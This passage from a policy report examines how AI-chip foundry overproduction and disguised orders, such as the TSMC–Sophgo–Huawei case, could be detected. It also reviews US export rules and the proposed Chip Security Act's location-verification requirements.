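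Memory orders provide a second count. Those 12,800 chips would need 76,800 memory stacks at six each, and an inspector could compare the memory makers' shipments with the number of accelerators delivered. Packaging records provide a third count. To hide its surplus, a foundry would have to falsify all these records consistently, and it would need other companies' help unless it also made the memory and the packages. But it could avoid the memory and packaging counts by selling bare chips to a buyer who had a separate supply of memory.

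Counting's large advantage over locking is that a mask edit does not defeat it, because an altered chip takes up as much of a wafer and needs as much memory as an unaltered one. But a lock works even if nobody knows how many chips the foundry made, and the designer can install it without asking the foundry to open its records.

On-site audits can check whether the records are true, but their timing matters. CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections of chip buyers should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, so that nobody can move the evidence first. The same reasoning applies to a factory, which might hold a surplus batch for only part of the year.

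### Activation at a separate packager

A designer without its own plant could have a trusted packaging company test and activate the chips. This would give much the same protection as activation at the designer's own site, except that the foundry could also overproduce with the packager's help.

American export rules do not require this separation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set up a list of approved packaging and test companies. Several of the 24 companies first listed are also foundries, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries. The Bureau treats separate packaging as a risk, because a foundry that does not control the final package cannot tell whether someone will combine its chips into a more powerful product.

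Both views are reasonable because they address different kinds of cheating. Splitting the work helps an honest designer control a dishonest foundry, but makes it harder for an honest foundry to see what a dishonest customer is building. A regulator worried about both could keep packaging at the foundry and move only activation elsewhere, such as to the plant that mounts the accelerators on boards.

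### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In the best-documented case of a foundry making AI chips for a forbidden user, the order was disguised. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has been under a strict US export ban since 2020 and could not lawfully buy advanced chips from TSMC. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Huawei obtained them in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered the chips as if they were its own product and passed them on.

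The scheme came to light in October 2024. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one processor may contain several.

The House committee puts the total at "millions" of dies and the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million. Both figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, not an official count. Senator Elizabeth Warren's July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) refers more cautiously to "potentially millions" of chips. TSMC received about $250 per die if there were two million dies, or about $170 if there were three million. These dies were made on an older process than the newest AI chips, but the per-die prices show how little of an accelerator's final price goes to the foundry for silicon.

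The US government opened an investigation, and in August 2026 the House committee still described a $1 billion penalty for TSMC as possible. The committee also said that TSMC had stopped supplying other firms over similar concerns.

Nothing in the public account suggests that TSMC made more dies than Sophgo ordered, so this was not overproduction. A lock would have made no difference because Sophgo, as the customer, would have received the keys and could have handed them to Huawei with the dies.

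A compulsory licence check, with a regulator holding the signing key, would have helped only if someone had made sure the design included it. Foundries are badly placed to do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that a contract may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that even with the file it is hard to judge how powerful a chip will be. It would be even harder to confirm that a hidden licence check works and that nothing in the design bypasses it.

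### The rule for foundries

The January 2025 Foundry Due Diligence Rule was the government's response to the Sophgo case. It has foundries and packagers rely on facts they can check rather than on the customer's description. Previously, a foundry was supposed to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau found that chips below that transistor count could also exceed the export limits, and that a customer could order a chip just under the threshold and have a packager build it into something more powerful.

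Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that any chip made in a 14/16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. The presumption can fall away in three ways:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple.
- The designer is "authorised", meaning that it is based in Taiwan or certain other places, has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to share information about itself and its chips.
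- An approved packaging company vouches for the number of transistors in the finished product.

A foundry must report every quarter on the chips it makes for authorised designers, giving the designer's name, the product and the quantity sold. These reports are the closest the rule comes to counting a foundry's output, but they would reveal little about overproduction, because the foundry writes them itself and gives the number of chips it sold rather than the number it made. It also does not have to report chips made for approved designers, who include the best-known AI chip companies.

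Warren points out that the rule does not itself require an export licence and relied on the worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation, and Warren argued that this had reopened the route Huawei used. The House committee said that, as far as it knew, foundries including TSMC had kept to the rule, but it asked the Bureau to confirm that the rule was still in force.

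In June 2026, two senators also urged the US government to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

A regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation also narrows the ways foundries and packagers can overcome that presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Shipping advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the government sees a risk of diversion now requires a licence, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. These changes make a disguised order harder to place, but they do not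 add a count of what foundries produce.

### Huawei chips made by SMIC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, also manufactures Ascend processors for Huawei. These are independent chips, since neither company answers to an authority that wants American governance features in them. Huawei can therefore sell two processors under the same name, one with a die from a disguised order at TSMC and the other with a die from SMIC.

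Huawei might lock these chips for its own reasons, such as to prevent SMIC from overproducing them. But Huawei would hold the keys, so the lock would not help an outside regulator. Huawei also would not need to remove a governance feature, because it would never have to include one.

Outsiders can only restrict what such a project needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that making chips above its export limits is extremely challenging without American technology, software and tools. In December 2024 it added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. These controls can limit the number and quality of SMIC's chips, but they have not stopped SMIC from producing Ascend processors.

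### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal to require security features on exported AI chips. In the version Rehman quotes, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on every covered chip that is exported, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination, using techniques that are already feasible when the law passes.

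Despite its name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. It could be a periodic inspection of the buyer's site, a company's certificate that it still has its chips, or a signal-based location check. For the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. According to Tavenner's interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only signal-based location checks and physical inspections currently meet the centre's standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based checks did.

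The Secretary would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, but could decide not to. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, any requirement might not apply until the end of 2030. Companies would also have to report chips whose location they could not confirm, including any that showed signs of tampering.

The Act would not mandate locks or licence checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's guide, quotes an earlier text under which the Act could not be read to require mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause covers anything that might hinder a chip's functions, and a lock hinders them until the designer activates the chip.

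### Objections and progress in Congress

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the Act. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). It also argues that hurried legislation could damage foreign customers' trust in American chips (*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). But the industry is divided. GeoComply, which provides location checks and would presumably gain business from the bill, signed a letter supporting it.

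Nvidia has publicly rejected backdoors and kill switches in its chips. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. In December 2025, the company announced software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. The claim that tracking is infeasible therefore looks weak, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

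Supporters want to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's main package of amendments would include the Act and two other chip bills. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a version by mid-October. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a slate of chip bills for the final package, but did not list them. At the start of December 2026, the Act was still a proposal, and its final wording could change.

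### Diversion after sale and the gap for overproduction

The Chip Security Act deals with genuine chips that are diverted after a sale, as in the known cases. In November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The two departments were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, over possible export violations involving Nvidia's chips.

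A location check works from a list of sold chips. A surplus chip would not be on the list, so no server would contact it and no inspector would notice it missing. The check might detect it if the foundry had given it the same identity as a genuine chip and the two responded from different places, but an owner could prevent this by keeping the surplus chip offline.

No law or bill described here targets a foundry that makes extra copies of an honest customer's AI chip. Exporting those copies to China without a licence would be illegal, but the authorities could act only after someone found the chips, as could a designer relying on its contract. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. The check might catch surplus copies in ordinary data centres, but not in a private one whose owner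 had disabled it.

### Authority over the designer or over the foundry

To stop surplus copies, a government needs authority only over the designer. It could require companies such as Nvidia to lock their chips and activate them at an approved site, perhaps as a condition of export. CNAS has proposed something similar for governance features in general, with chips that contain them facing lighter export restrictions. The foundry would manufacture whatever design it received, and would need no inspectors as long as it didn't alter the masks.

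To detect altered copies, a government would need more than authority over the designer. The designer can image samples of the chips it receives, but it has no right to examine wafers the foundry keeps or check which masks are in the machines. The government would need access to the plant, its mask records and its scrap, and the power to compare them with orders for memory and packaging.

For disguised orders, the designer breaks the rules, so the government needs authority over the foundry and the packager. The United States already claims this authority over plants abroad through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to advanced chips made in other countries using certain American technology, software or equipment. The November 2026 regulation kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced AI chips.

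The same legal power could support a rule on overproduction. The Bureau of Industry and Security could extend the quarterly reports to approved designers and ask foundries how many wafers they started, chips they scrapped and masks they made, as well as how many chips they sold. It would need a way to check the answers, and inspectors in Taiwan or South Korea would need the consent of those governments.

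A mandate covering independent chips would need authority over a designer and a foundry that both reject it. For Huawei and SMIC, that means persuading the Chinese government to accept inspections under an international agreement. Until then, other governments can restrict only the equipment, memory and software they control.
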